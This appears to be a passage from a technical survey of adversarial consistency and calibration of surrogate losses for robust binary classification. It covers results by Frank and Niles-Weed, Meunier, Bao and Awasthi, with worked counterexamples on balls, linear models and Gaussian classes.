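The counterexample depends on the two labels being equally likely. Suppose that 60% of the labels are +1 at every point of the ball. The best constant score for the logistic loss is then log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405, with a loss of 0.673. The losses of the classifiers fₙ still level off at 0.693, so they no longer approach the minimum. But as the split between the labels gets closer to even, the gap between 0.693 and the minimum quickly becomes too small to matter in practice. If 51% of the labels are +1, the lowest adversarial logistic loss is only about 0.0002 below 0.693. A training run that ended 0.0003 above the minimum could still have produced a classifier with a robust error of 100%, when 49% was attainable.

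The even chance can arise even when the labels are unambiguous. In the earlier example on a line, with label −1 at 0, label +1 at 1 and ε = 0.6, an input that the adversary has moved to 0.5 is equally likely to have come from either class. If a classifier gives that point the score α, the classifier's adversarial surrogate risk is at least φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2, which is at least φ(0) because φ is convex. Consider a classifier whose score is 1/n up to 0.5 and −1/n beyond it. Its adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to the minimum, φ(0), as n grows. Yet it mislabels both inputs even when the adversary does nothing, so its robust error is 100%, whereas a constant nonzero score would have a robust error of 50%. The argument still works if we spread each input over a short interval instead of concentrating the data at two points.

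On the ball, a constant score of exactly zero attains the minimum surrogate risk. If a score of zero counts as predicting one particular label, this classifier always predicts that label and has the lowest possible robust error. Yet classifiers arbitrarily close to it can have the highest possible robust error. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) points out that this cannot happen in ordinary classification, where a loss is consistent exactly when every minimiser of the surrogate risk, with infinite scores allowed, also minimises the error. With an adversary, a proof has to deal with sequences of classifiers that approach the minimum, which are what training produces.

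### When a loss is calibrated

Meunier and colleagues worked out which losses are calibrated when the conditional risk takes the adversary into account. They proved two theorems about a continuous loss φ:

- If φ is adversarially calibrated, then it is calibrated in the ordinary sense, and a score of 0 does not minimise φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2.
- If φ meets both of those conditions, never increases, and strictly decreases near 0, then it is adversarially calibrated.

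The proof of the first theorem puts all the data at one input x, with an even chance of each label. The classifier scores x at −1/n and every other input at 1/n. As on the ball, its conditional risk tends to φ(0) as n grows, while the adversary always succeeds. A loss is therefore not adversarially calibrated if φ(0) is its lowest conditional risk, which is true of every convex loss. Consistency requires calibration, so no convex loss is adversarially consistent.

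The proof of the second theorem has two cases. In the first, η is not 1/2. The adversarial conditional risk at x is at least as large as the ordinary conditional risk computed from the score at any single point of the neighbourhood. If the adversarial risk is close to its minimum, then the ordinary risk is too, at every point. Ordinary calibration then implies that the score has the correct sign throughout the neighbourhood, so the adversary cannot change the predicted class.

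If η = 1/2, suppose that some classifiers approach the lowest conditional risk but keep both signs in the neighbourhood, with a negative score α at one point and a positive score β at another. Both scores must come close to minimising φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2. Since zero is not a minimiser, neither score can drift towards zero, and the loss at α stays above the loss at β by some fixed amount. The adversary uses α against label +1 and β against label −1, which gives a conditional risk of at least

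φ(α)/2 + φ(−β)/2 = [φ(β)/2 + φ(−β)/2] + [φ(α) − φ(β)]/2

The first bracket is at least the minimum, and the second is bounded away from zero. The risk therefore cannot approach the minimum, which contradicts the assumption.

Some non-convex losses also fail this test. The ordinary sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^α), satisfies φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α. When the two labels are equally likely, every score, including zero, therefore has a conditional risk of 1/2, so the sigmoid is not adversarially calibrated. On the ball, the adversarial sigmoid loss of the classifiers fₙ falls to its minimum of 0.5, but their robust error is 100%. Meunier and colleagues showed that the same happens for any loss that is an odd function plus a constant. This includes the unshifted ramp loss, which is a straight slope between two flat ends.

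Their remedy is to shift such a loss to the right. The shifted sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) with τ above 0. With τ = 1, the loss at a score of zero is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), about 0.731. When both classes are equally likely, this is also the conditional risk at zero. The risk is 0.551 at a score of 3 and 0.508 at a score of 5, and it approaches 0.5 as the score grows in either direction, so a score near zero is now among the worst choices. On the ball, the adversarial loss of fₙ tends to 0.731, while a large constant score brings it close to 0.5, so minimising this loss excludes the bad sequence. Any positive shift is enough for the theorem, but a smaller shift penalises small scores less. With τ = 0.1, the loss of fₙ tends to 0.525, while that of a large constant score is still close to 0.5.

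### Exactly which losses are consistent

The calibration theorems left consistency open. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that the shifted losses are consistent but proved only a weaker result. It concerns optimal attacks that the adversary fixes in advance, without seeing the classifier, where an optimal attack is one that makes the data as hard to classify as possible. They proved that, for a family of losses that includes the shifted and unshifted sigmoids, driving the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the ordinary error on data attacked in this way to its minimum. The unshifted sigmoid shows how much weaker this is than consistency. On the ball the classes already coincide, so leaving the data alone is an optimal attack, and fₙ has an error of 50% against it but 100% against an adversary who reacts to the classifier.

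Frank and Niles-Weed settled the question for all losses that are continuous, non-negative and non-increasing and tend to zero for large margins. Write C*(1/2) for the lowest value of φ(α)/2 + φ(−α)/2. Their theorem is that

φ is adversarially consistent if and only if C*(1/2) < φ(0)

| Loss | φ(0) | C*(1/2) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
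| Exponential | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The ball counterexample proves the "only if" half, since it works whenever C*(1/2) equals φ(0), and C*(1/2) never exceeds φ(0). The "if" half is surprising because it rules out every other cause of failure, even though the adversary links the scores at different inputs.

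The proof starts from a minimax theorem. It states that the lowest adversarial surrogate risk equals the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the data produced by the best attack fixed in advance. In other words, an adversary who has to commit before seeing the classifier can do as much damage to the best achievable risk as one who reacts. Suppose that a sequence of classifiers drives the adversarial surrogate risk to its minimum, and take an optimal fixed attack. Frank and Niles-Weed show that two things must happen:

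1. The ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data tends to its minimum.
2. In the limit, the fixed attack causes as much surrogate loss as an attack tailored to each classifier.

If the same two statements hold with the 0/1 loss in place of φ, the robust error tends to its minimum. The first statement is easy to convert from φ to the 0/1 loss, because this requires only ordinary consistency on the attacked data, which any loss with C*(1/2) < φ(0) has.

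The second statement is harder, because the 0/1 loss jumps at zero. On the ball with the logistic loss, fₙ has a surrogate loss of φ(1/n)/2 + φ(−1/n)/2 on the unperturbed data and φ(−1/n) under the tailored attack. Both tend to 0.693 as n grows, so the second statement holds for φ. The corresponding errors stay at 50% and 100%, because a change in score that barely affects the surrogate loss can still change the label.

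The condition C*(1/2) < φ(0) prevents this. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that under this condition there is a band of scores from −c to c in which the conditional risk exceeds its minimum by at least a fixed amount, whatever the value of η. As classifiers approach the minimum risk, the share of attacked data with scores in that band must therefore shrink to zero. Outside the band, changing a score's sign changes the loss by at least a fixed amount, so an attack that matches the tailored one in surrogate loss must also match it in errors. For the ρ-margin loss, the scores that minimise the conditional risk are always at least ρ in absolute value, and for the shifted sigmoid they are infinite.

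For the ρ-margin loss, a classifier's excess robust error is at most its excess adversarial ρ-margin risk. This follows because the ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the 0/1 loss, and the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk equals the lowest robust error. If training ends within 0.02 of the lowest adversarial ρ-margin risk, the robust error is within two percentage points of its minimum. Frank has since proved a linear bound for every adversarially consistent loss. No bound of this kind can hold on all distributions for the logistic loss, because on the ball the excess surrogate risk of fₙ goes to zero while its excess robust error stays at 50 percentage points.

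### Scores of exactly zero

The papers disagree partly because they treat a score of zero differently. Awasthi and colleagues count an example as a mistake whenever y·f(x′) ≤ 0 for some allowed x′, so a score of zero is wrong for both labels. Bao and colleagues do the same for the robust loss, but read zero as a prediction of +1 in the ordinary 0/1 loss. Meunier and colleagues read it as +1 throughout, and Frank and Niles-Weed read it as −1.

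Meunier and colleagues object to the first convention, which counts a score of zero as wrong for both labels. In their example, all the data sit at one input, and each label occurs half the time. A constant score of zero minimises any convex surrogate risk, but under this convention its error is 100%, while any nonzero score has an error of 50%. So no convex loss would be consistent, even without an adversary, and the established theorem for ordinary classification would be false. They conclude that this convention is unsuited to the study of consistency. If zero counts as +1, its error is also 50%, and the example no longer shows inconsistency.

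This is a fair criticism of any proof that relies on scores of exactly zero, but the main negative results do not. The classifiers fₙ never give a score of zero, so their robust error on the ball is 100% however scores of zero are counted, while a constant nonzero score has a robust error of 50%. The proofs that no convex loss is adversarially calibrated and that the ordinary sigmoid fails use the same ±1/n scores. The criticism does not affect the positive half of the characterisation either. Minimising sequences of a consistent loss keep their scores on the attacked data away from zero, and Frank and Niles-Weed's proof still works if scores of zero count as mistakes for both labels.

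Awasthi and colleagues state in their abstract that, without assumptions about the distribution, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting. If they mean classifiers of any form, this contradicts Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem, since the shifted sigmoid and the ρ-margin loss are both continuous. The convention does not explain this contradiction either. In their introduction, Awasthi and colleagues make the narrower claim that many losses calibrated for particular restricted classes are not consistent for those classes, which is compatible with the theorem.

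### An earlier result on proper losses

Cranko, Menon and colleagues (2018), in *Monge blunts Bayes*, had already proved a negative result of a different kind. They consider proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so the theory covers the logistic loss. Their baseline is a "blunt" predictor that outputs 1/2 for every input, which gives a risk of log 2, or about 0.693, under the logistic loss.

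Their theorem gives a lower bound on the adversarial surrogate risk. For any transformation of the inputs that the adversary is able to make,

lowest adversarial risk ≥ risk of the blunt predictor − β/2

where β measures how well the classifiers available to the learner can still separate the two classes after the transformation. For the logistic loss with equally common classes, β is half the largest difference that any available classifier can achieve between the average score of the +1 inputs and that of the −1 inputs. The bound is easy to derive in this case. The logistic loss is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at zero, log 2 − α/2, and averaging the tangent over the transformed examples gives the right-hand side.

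If the adversary can make β small, no training method can do much better than the blunt predictor. For example, if β is 0.14, every available classifier has an adversarial logistic loss of at least about 0.62. On the ball, the classes already coincide, so β is zero and the bound is 0.693, which is the true minimum.

Bao and colleagues describe this work as showing that no canonical proper loss can minimise the robust 0/1 loss, but its theorem proves less. (Canonical proper losses, such as the logistic loss, are convex in the score.) The theorem gives conditions under which the surrogate risk must stay high, and it does not compare a classifier's robust error with the lowest attainable. A surrogate risk near 0.693 does not settle that comparison either. In the ball example, small constant scores and the classifiers fₙ both have a risk near 0.693, but their robust errors are 50% and 100% respectively.

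### One distribution and some bad sequences

A single bad sequence on a single distribution is enough to disprove adversarial consistency, so the theorem does not imply that every way of minimising the surrogate fails, even on the ball. Constant scores of 1/n also drive the adversarial logistic loss to its minimum of 0.693, and their robust error is 50%. They approach the minimum faster, with a loss of 0.694 at n = 10, against 0.744 for f₁₀. The theorem does not determine which of the two sequences, if either, gradient descent on a real network would resemble.

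It also doesn't show how common such distributions are. Frank calls the ball example "fairly atypical", which seems right, because its two classes are indistinguishable and nobody would train a classifier to separate them. In the example with inputs at 0 and 1, the labels are perfectly clear, but ε is more than half the distance between the classes. Frank has proved that minimising a convex loss does minimise the robust error on some other distributions.

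## Linear models and small networks

In the counterexamples on the ball, the classifier can be any function of the input. When it is restricted to a class H, the classifier in H with the lowest surrogate risk may not have the lowest robust error, even if every label is unambiguous and some classifier in H has zero robust error.

Suppose each input has two features. The first always equals 0.2 times the label. The second equals 0.9 times the label in 90% of examples and −0.9 times the label in the other 10%. Suppose also that the classifiers are linear, f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1, and that ε = 0.15 in the Euclidean norm, so the worst margin is the clean margin minus 0.15.

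| Weights | Adversarial hinge loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0% |
| (0.27, 0.96), the hinge minimiser | 0.40 | 10% |

The weights (1, 0) use only the reliable feature and give every example a worst-case margin of 0.05. Minimising the adversarial hinge loss instead puts more weight on the strong feature. Every input has length 0.92, so no clean margin α can exceed 0.92, and the loss on each example is 1.15 − α. Minimising it therefore maximises the average margin, which is largest when the weights point in the direction of the average of y·x, (0.2, 0.72). The resulting classifier mislabels the misleading 10% of examples even without an adversary.

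The fixed length of w causes this failure. The weights (20, 0) make the same predictions as (1, 0), but their worst margin is 1 on every example, so their adversarial hinge loss is zero. If w could have any length, minimising the adversarial hinge loss would bring the robust error to zero, because the loss is an upper bound on the error. Most theory on linear models nevertheless fixes the length, because this makes the robust error easy to analyse.

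### Linear models with weights of length one

When ‖w‖ = 1, the robust 0/1 loss is the ordinary 0/1 loss shifted right by ε. The score of an input x can take any value between −‖x‖ and ‖x‖, and calibration is defined by comparing the conditional risks of these scores.

Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated to the shifted loss. At an input with norm greater than ε whose labels are equally likely, a score between −ε and ε is wrong for both labels under the shifted loss, so its conditional risk is 1, while a score outside that band has a conditional risk of 1/2. A calibrated surrogate must therefore give every score in the band a strictly higher conditional risk than the best score outside it. But for a convex φ, as on the ball, the conditional risk is lowest at α = 0, which is inside the band. For the logistic loss with ε = 0.5, it is 0.693 at zero and 0.724 at the edge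 of the band. The theorem also covers adversarial training, which minimises φ(α − ε), because this is convex in α whenever φ is convex.

Some bounded losses do better. Bao and colleagues consider a loss φ that is bounded, continuous and non-increasing, with two further properties:

- φ(−α) > φ(α) for every α above ε and up to 1;
- for every η, the conditional risk is quasi-concave in the score, meaning that as the score increases the risk may rise and then fall, but may not fall and then rise.

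Such a loss is calibrated if and only if

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with ε < α ≤ 1

The shifted sigmoid satisfies this for any τ above 0, but the unshifted sigmoid does not. The ramp loss, min(1, max(0, (1 − α)/2)), must be shifted to the right by between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a shift of 0.5 is too small, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is then 1.5 for every score α between −0.5 and 0.5. If an input has length 0.3 and evenly split labels, all the scores available to it therefore have the same expected surrogate loss, whether or not they are robust.

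The 2020 version of the paper allowed any shift of the ramp loss between 0 and 2. Its definition of calibration compared the conditional risk at each input with the lowest conditional risk at any input, which did not account for short inputs being able to receive only small scores. The corrigendum compares each input with the best score available at that input. With this change, the shift must lie between 0.9 and 1.1 when ε = 0.1.

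### Fewer ambiguous labels

The proof against convex losses uses an input with evenly split labels. Massart's noise condition excludes such inputs by requiring |2η(x) − 1| ≥ ξ for some fixed ξ > 0, so the likelier label always has a probability of at least (1 + ξ)/2. The corrigendum added a positive result under this condition:

- the hinge loss is calibrated for every ξ > 0, with any shift to the right;
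- the logistic loss is calibrated if ξ > tanh(ε/2).

The difference arises because the two conditional risks are minimised at different scores. When η > 1/2, the conditional hinge risk for scores between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2η − 1)α, which falls as α grows. The best score is therefore the largest available, ‖x‖, which is robust if any score is. The conditional logistic risk is lowest at log(η/(1 − η)), which can be small. With η = (1 + ξ)/2, this score exceeds ε exactly when ξ > tanh(ε/2).

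| ε | tanh(ε/2) | Probability that the likelier label must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.245 | 62.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.422 | 71.1% |

These requirements are mild when ε is small. The logistic result applies to the loss on the clean margin, φ(α), whereas adversarial training minimises φ(α − ε). The same calculation for φ(α − ε) gives a slightly lower threshold, (1 − e^(−2ε))/(3 + e^(−2ε)), or about 0.047 at ε = 0.1. For the hinge loss, the theorem covers adversarial training directly, since the adversary only shifts the loss by ε.

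### Generalised linear models and ReLU networks

Awasthi and colleagues extended the negative results to larger classes. A generalised linear model has the score g(w·x) + b, where ‖w‖ = 1, the offset b lies between −G and G, and g is continuous and non-decreasing. One example of g is the ReLU function, max(0, t). A one-layer ReLU network adds up several such units, each with its own weights:

f(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₖ·max(0, wₖ·x)

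For both classes, no convex loss of the clean margin is calibrated, and neither is the supremum of a convex, non-increasing loss over the neighbourhood. For generalised linear models, this result requires G to be large enough; with the ReLU function, G > ε suffices. The published version of the paper also covers networks with many layers.

The proof for networks makes only weak assumptions about H. The class must contain the zero function, and at some input x, one function in H must be positive throughout the neighbourhood and another negative throughout. If the two labels are equally likely at x, the zero function attains the lowest conditional surrogate risk, φ(0). But Awasthi and colleagues count a score of zero as a mistake for both labels, so the zero function has a robust loss of 1, while a function with a constant sign over the neighbourhood has a robust loss of 1/2.

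The result for networks does not depend on that way of counting zeros. If a network's score takes both signs close to x, dividing its output weights by a growing n produces the same failure as on the ball, but with classifiers that belong to H.

The supremum of the ρ-margin loss over the neighbourhood is calibrated for every symmetric class, meaning a class that contains −f whenever it contains f, as linear models and neural networks do. Applied to the clean margin instead, the loss is calibrated for linear models with unit weights if and only if ρ > ε.

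### Calibration without consistency

In the 2020 version of their paper, Bao and colleagues inferred that calibrated losses are also consistent. Awasthi and colleagues showed that this does not follow for linear models, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

The inference needs minimisability, which requires the lowest risk in H to equal the average of the lowest conditional risks at each input. The two-feature data do not meet this condition. For any single input, the loss is lowest when the weights point along it (or directly away from it, if its label is −1), which gives a clean margin of 0.92 and an adversarial hinge loss of 0.23. The average of the pointwise minima is therefore 0.23, but no single w has an average loss below 0.40. The labels are certain, so Massart's condition holds with ξ = 1, and the hinge loss is calibrated under that condition. Minimising the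 hinge loss still gives a robust error of 10%, although zero is attainable.

A calibrated non-convex loss can fail on the same data. One example is the adversarial ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.2. The weights (1, 0) have a worst margin of 0.05 on every example, which gives a loss of 0.75. The weights (0.22, 0.98), which point along the common inputs, have a loss of 0 on 90% of examples and 1 on the rest. Their average loss of 0.1 is the minimum, and their robust error is again 10%.

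Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for linear models with unit weights, no continuous loss of the clean margin is consistent on every distribution, and neither is the supremum of any continuous, non-increasing loss. The statement in their abstract sounds broader but rests on this theorem. When limited to these linear models, it does not conflict with Frank and Niles-Weed's result, which lets the classifier be any function.

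To prove it, they spread inputs over a disc, label them with a linear classifier w\*, and then flip some labels at random, more often in some regions than in others. They choose the flip rates so that w\* still has the lowest robust error among linear classifiers, but the surrogate loss is lowest for a classifier far from w\*.

For non-increasing losses, a variant of the two-feature data gives a shorter argument. Let ψ(α) be the loss at clean margin α, including any effect of the adversary.

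1. Make the reliable feature only slightly larger than ε, choose the strong feature so that every input has length 1, and let the strong feature mislead in a small share p of the examples.
2. A classifier with no robust errors must put almost all its weight on the reliable feature. All its margins are then just above ε, and because ψ is continuous, its loss is close to ψ(ε).
3. A classifier that points along the common inputs has a margin of 1 on them. If p is small, its loss is close to ψ(1).
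4. If ψ(1) < ψ(ε), the surrogate therefore prefers a classifier with a robust error of p to one with a robust error of zero.
5. If ψ(1) = ψ(ε), the surrogate is flat between ε and 1. It then does not distinguish a robust score from one at the edge of the band, and a single input of length 1 is enough to show inconsistency.

In this argument the excess error is only p, which may be very small for a particular loss, so the theorem shows that some excess is always possible but not that it is large.

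### Realizable data

Consistency can return on particular distributions. Awasthi and colleagues give three conditions under which minimising a loss φ of the clean margin over H also minimises the robust error:

- the lowest robust error in H is zero;
- some classifier in H has the lowest ordinary surrogate risk that any function can have;
- φ is calibrated for H.

For linear models, the guarantee requires only that the best linear classifier has the lowest robust error of any classifier, linear or not. That error need not be zero. If the best surrogate risk in the hypothesis class H is slightly above the lowest possible, the guarantee weakens by a corresponding amount.

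On the two-feature data, the ρ-margin loss of the clean margin, with ρ = 0.2, meets all three conditions because ρ exceeds ε and the weights (1, 0) have zero loss and zero robust error. Any example with a clean margin of at most 0.15 has a loss of at least 0.25, so the robust error is at most four times the surrogate risk. The hinge loss does not meet the condition on the surrogate risk, because some function has an ordinary hinge risk of zero but no linear classifier with unit weights has a risk below 0.25. Zero robust error in H is therefore not enough, and Awasthi and colleagues found the same in a simulation.

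They state a similar theorem for losses that take the supremum over the neighbourhood, as adversarial training does. It requires zero robust error in H, a classifier in H with the lowest possible *ordinary* surrogate risk, and calibration of the supremum loss. For linear models with unit weights, these conditions do not guarantee that minimising the supremum loss also minimises the robust error. The two-feature data satisfy them for the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.2, yet the minimiser of the adversarial ρ-margin loss has a robust error of 10%.

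Because the adversarial surrogate risk is an upper bound on the robust error, minimising it also minimises the robust error whenever classifiers in H can bring the surrogate risk to zero, whether or not the loss is convex. The two-feature data satisfy this condition when ρ = 0.05. In an earlier version of their paper, Awasthi and colleagues claimed this guarantee for the adversarial ρ-margin loss only when the classifiers are one-layer networks with unlimited output weights. That narrower claim avoids the counterexample, because multiplying the output weights of a robust network by a large constant brings its loss close to zero.

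Awasthi and colleagues conclude that many of the losses in common use "do not benefit from any guarantee". This is correct if a guarantee means consistency on every distribution. But they prove that no continuous loss has this guarantee for linear models with unit weights, not even the ρ-margin loss that they recommend, so the case for that loss depends on calibration and on conditions about the data. They also suggest that uncalibrated losses may explain why networks are much less accurate under attack than on clean inputs. This is speculative, because their experiments used only linear models on simulated points in the plane.

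### Noisy halfspaces

Even an inconsistent loss may lead to a classifier that is close to the best. In *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) study halfspaces, which are classifiers that predict the sign of w·x. They bound the gap between the trained classifier's robust error and the lowest robust error of any halfspace. Their theorems allow wrong labels in any pattern but need assumptions about the inputs. They cite a 2016 result by Daniely that, without such assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best, even without an adversary.

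Their theorem for cross-entropy assumes that every input has length at most 1, and that the density of the inputs projected onto any plane through the origin is bounded above everywhere and bounded below near the origin. The algorithm is gradient descent from w = 0, with the exact worst perturbation at each step and no constraint on the length of w. For perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm, some step gives a halfspace with a robust error of order √OPT, ignoring logarithmic factors.

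The square root comes from a trade-off in the length of the weights. Take the best halfspace, scale its weights to length L, and choose a small distance κ. The examples fall into three groups:

- A share OPT are robust errors, and each has a loss of at most about L.
- A share of order κ + ε are robustly correct but lie within ε + κ of the boundary. Each has a loss of at most log 2.
- The rest have a worst margin of at least Lκ, and so a loss of at most e^(−Lκ).

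Setting L = log(1/OPT)/κ makes the loss in the last group at most OPT. Up to constants and logarithms, the total is then OPT/κ + κ, plus a term in ε of order at most OPT. The total is smallest at κ = √OPT, where it is of order √OPT. Because the surrogate risk is convex in w, gradient descent finds weights whose risk is at most about this size, and the upper bound then implies a robust error of the same order. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the large L that makes the loss small on correctly classified examples also makes it large on mistakes.

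Zou and colleagues then replace cross-entropy with a bounded sigmoidal loss, equal to e^(−α/ε) for α > 0 and 2 − e^(α/ε) for α ≤ 0, and rescale w to length one after every step. A mistake now costs at most 2. The robust error falls to order OPT for the Euclidean norm. For the ℓ∞ norm, both guarantees get worse as the number of input features d grows. Cross-entropy reaches order d^(1/4)·√OPT + d^(1/2)·OPT, and the sigmoidal loss reaches d^(1/4)·OPT in the worst case. With OPT = 1%, and setting constants and logarithms aside, these come to:

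| Adversary | Cross-entropy | Sigmoidal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 10% | 1% |
| ℓ∞ norm, d = 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 81% | 5.3% |

These figures are guaranteed upper bounds, not measurements of trained classifiers, so cross-entropy may do better than √OPT on any given distribution. The sigmoidal loss also fails the test for adversarial consistency, since φ(α) + φ(−α) = 2 for every α. It probably has a stronger guarantee here because it is bounded.

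The assumptions also limit the size of the adversary's perturbations, ε. Because the inputs are dense near the origin, a share at least proportional to ε lies within ε of any halfspace's boundary, and all of these inputs count as robust errors. OPT is therefore at least a constant times ε, so if OPT is 1%, ε can be at most of the order of 0.01. The sigmoidal theorem for the Euclidean norm also requires the best robust halfspace to have an ordinary error of at most order ε. In the Euclidean case, if inputs in d dimensions have length at most 1, the peak density of their projection onto some plane must grow at least in proportion to d, so the constant in the cross-entropy bound cannot stay the same as d increases.

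Cross-entropy has a better guarantee when no inputs lie near the boundary. Suppose every input, including those the best halfspace mislabels, lies at least m from that halfspace's boundary, with m > ε. Adversarial training on cross-entropy then reaches a robust error of order OPT/(m − ε). This bound is proportional to OPT, as for the sigmoidal loss, but with m = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and OPT = 1%, it allows an error of 20%, ignoring constants.

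The pattern of the noise also matters. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, 2020) gives a simple and efficient algorithm for learning robust halfspaces when each label is flipped at random with the same probability, rather than in an arbitrary pattern. According to Zou and colleagues, that algorithm is ordinary gradient descent on a convex loss, without perturbed inputs.

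## Data on which minimising a convex loss does minimise the robust error

Minimising a convex loss does minimise the robust error on many distributions, although no convex loss is adversarially consistent on all of them. The simplest examples are realizable distributions, where some classifier has zero robust error.

### Realizable data

If a classifier has zero robust error, we can set its score to c wherever it predicts +1 and to −c wherever it predicts −1. Every example then has a worst-case margin of c, so the adversarial surrogate risk is φ(c). For the hinge loss this is zero once c reaches 1, and for the logistic and exponential losses it tends to zero as c grows. The infimum of the surrogate risk is therefore zero. The robust error is at most the surrogate risk divided by φ(0), so it also tends to zero for any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk tends to zero.

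Frank states this result for every continuous, non-increasing loss with φ(0) > 0 that tends to zero for large margins. The loss need not be convex, or even consistent in the ordinary sense. The kinked loss of Bartlett and colleagues fails on some distributions even without an adversary, but it and the unshifted sigmoid both work on realizable data.

Whether a distribution is realizable depends on ε. In the earlier example with label −1 at 0 and label +1 at 1, a classifier can have zero robust error if ε is below 0.5. If ε is 0.5 or more, the adversary can move both inputs to the same point, and convex losses fail. In general, a distribution is realizable if every +1 input lies more than 2ε from every −1 input. A gap of exactly 2ε is enough if the inputs have a density, so that any set of zero volume has probability zero.

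### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

Realizable data have no ambiguous labels. For noisier data, Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, found that minimising a convex loss minimises the robust error exactly when there is essentially only one adversarial Bayes classifier, meaning a classifier with the lowest possible robust error. At least one such classifier always exists.

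The word "essentially" needs a careful definition. Without an adversary, two classifiers are interchangeable if they differ only on a set of probability zero. With an adversary they may not be: on the ball, changing a constant classifier's prediction at the centre alone raises the robust error from 50% to 100%. But two classifiers can also disagree on a region of positive probability without any effect on the robust error. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, therefore proposed a different test:

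- Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if we can combine them in any way and still have an adversarial Bayes classifier. A combination must agree with both wherever they agree, and may predict either label wherever they disagree.
- The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two of them are equivalent in this sense.

One of Frank's examples shows a harmless disagreement. Suppose 10% of examples have label −1, spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, and the other 90% have label +1, spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.2, always predicting +1 has the lowest possible robust error, 10%. Predicting −1 on any part of the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 changes nothing, because the adversary can still move every −1 input out of that interval and cannot move any +1 input into it. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique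 up to degeneracy here. (The choice still affects the ordinary error, which is 10% for the constant classifier and 8% for one that predicts −1 on the whole of that interval.)

On the ball, by contrast, uniqueness fails because "always +1" and "always −1" are both adversarial Bayes classifiers but one of their combinations is not. That combination predicts +1 everywhere except at the centre, and its robust error is 100%.

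Frank's theorem covers any loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense and has C\*(1/2) = φ(0), which includes the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. If the inputs have a density, then

φ is adversarially consistent on the distribution if and only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

The condition does not mention φ, so these losses all succeed or fail on the same distributions.

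### The condition in terms of the attack

An equivalent condition uses an optimal attack that the adversary fixes in advance, as in the minimax theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed. For such an attack, η\*(x) is the probability that the label is +1 given that the attacked input is x. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when, for some optimal attack, the share of attacked examples with η\* = 1/2 is zero.

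If uniqueness fails, a sequence like the one on the ball shows that the loss is inconsistent. Some combination of two adversarial Bayes classifiers has a higher robust error than either, and the two disagree only where η\* = 1/2. The sequence gives inputs in that region scores of 1/n or −1/n, with signs matching that combination, and gives all other inputs their best scores. As n grows, the surrogate risk tends to its minimum, because zero is a best score when the labels are equally likely. The predictions are the same for every n, so the robust error stays too high. This half of the proof requires the inputs to have a density.

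If no attacked examples have η\* = 1/2, small scores raise the surrogate risk, although only slightly when η\* is close to 1/2. Suppose we set aside a small share of the attacked examples, those with η\* closest to 1/2. For the rest, small scores raise the risk by at least some fixed amount. When the surrogate risk is near its minimum, almost all of the remaining examples must therefore get scores of the correct sign that stay away from zero, and Frank and Niles-Weed's argument for consistent losses applies to them. We can make the share set aside as small as we like, so the robust error tends to its minimum. This half does not need a density, and it covers realizable data, where η\* is always 0 or 1.

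### Gaussian classes

Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the inputs with labels −1 and +1 follow Gaussian distributions on a line with means −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 1. Frank shows that for Gaussians with equal variances and equal weights, uniqueness holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means, so here when ε < 1.

The optimal attack moves each class towards the other by ε. With ε = 0.5, the attacked means are −0.5 and 0.5, and the two labels are equally likely only at the midpoint, which has probability zero. With ε = 1, both means are 0, so the attacked classes coincide and η\* is 1/2 everywhere, as on the ball. For larger ε, the adversary can still make the classes coincide by moving each by 1.

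| ε | Lowest robust error | Lowest adversarial logistic loss | Convex losses consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0.356 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.582 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 46.0% | 0.688 | Yes |
| 1 or more | 50% | 0.693 | No |

For ε below 1, predicting +1 to the right of zero is best both with and without an adversary, so robustness does not reduce ordinary accuracy. For ε of 1 or more, the two constant classifiers are both optimal but not equivalent. If a classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at isolated points spaced ε apart, where it is −1/n, its adversarial logistic loss tends to the minimum of 0.693 as n grows, but its robust error is 100% for every n.

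The change at ε = 1 is abrupt only in the limit. At ε = 0.99 the logistic loss is consistent, but its lowest adversarial risk is only 0.00005 below 0.693. That gap is too small to matter in practice, as it is when the labels on the ball are nearly even.

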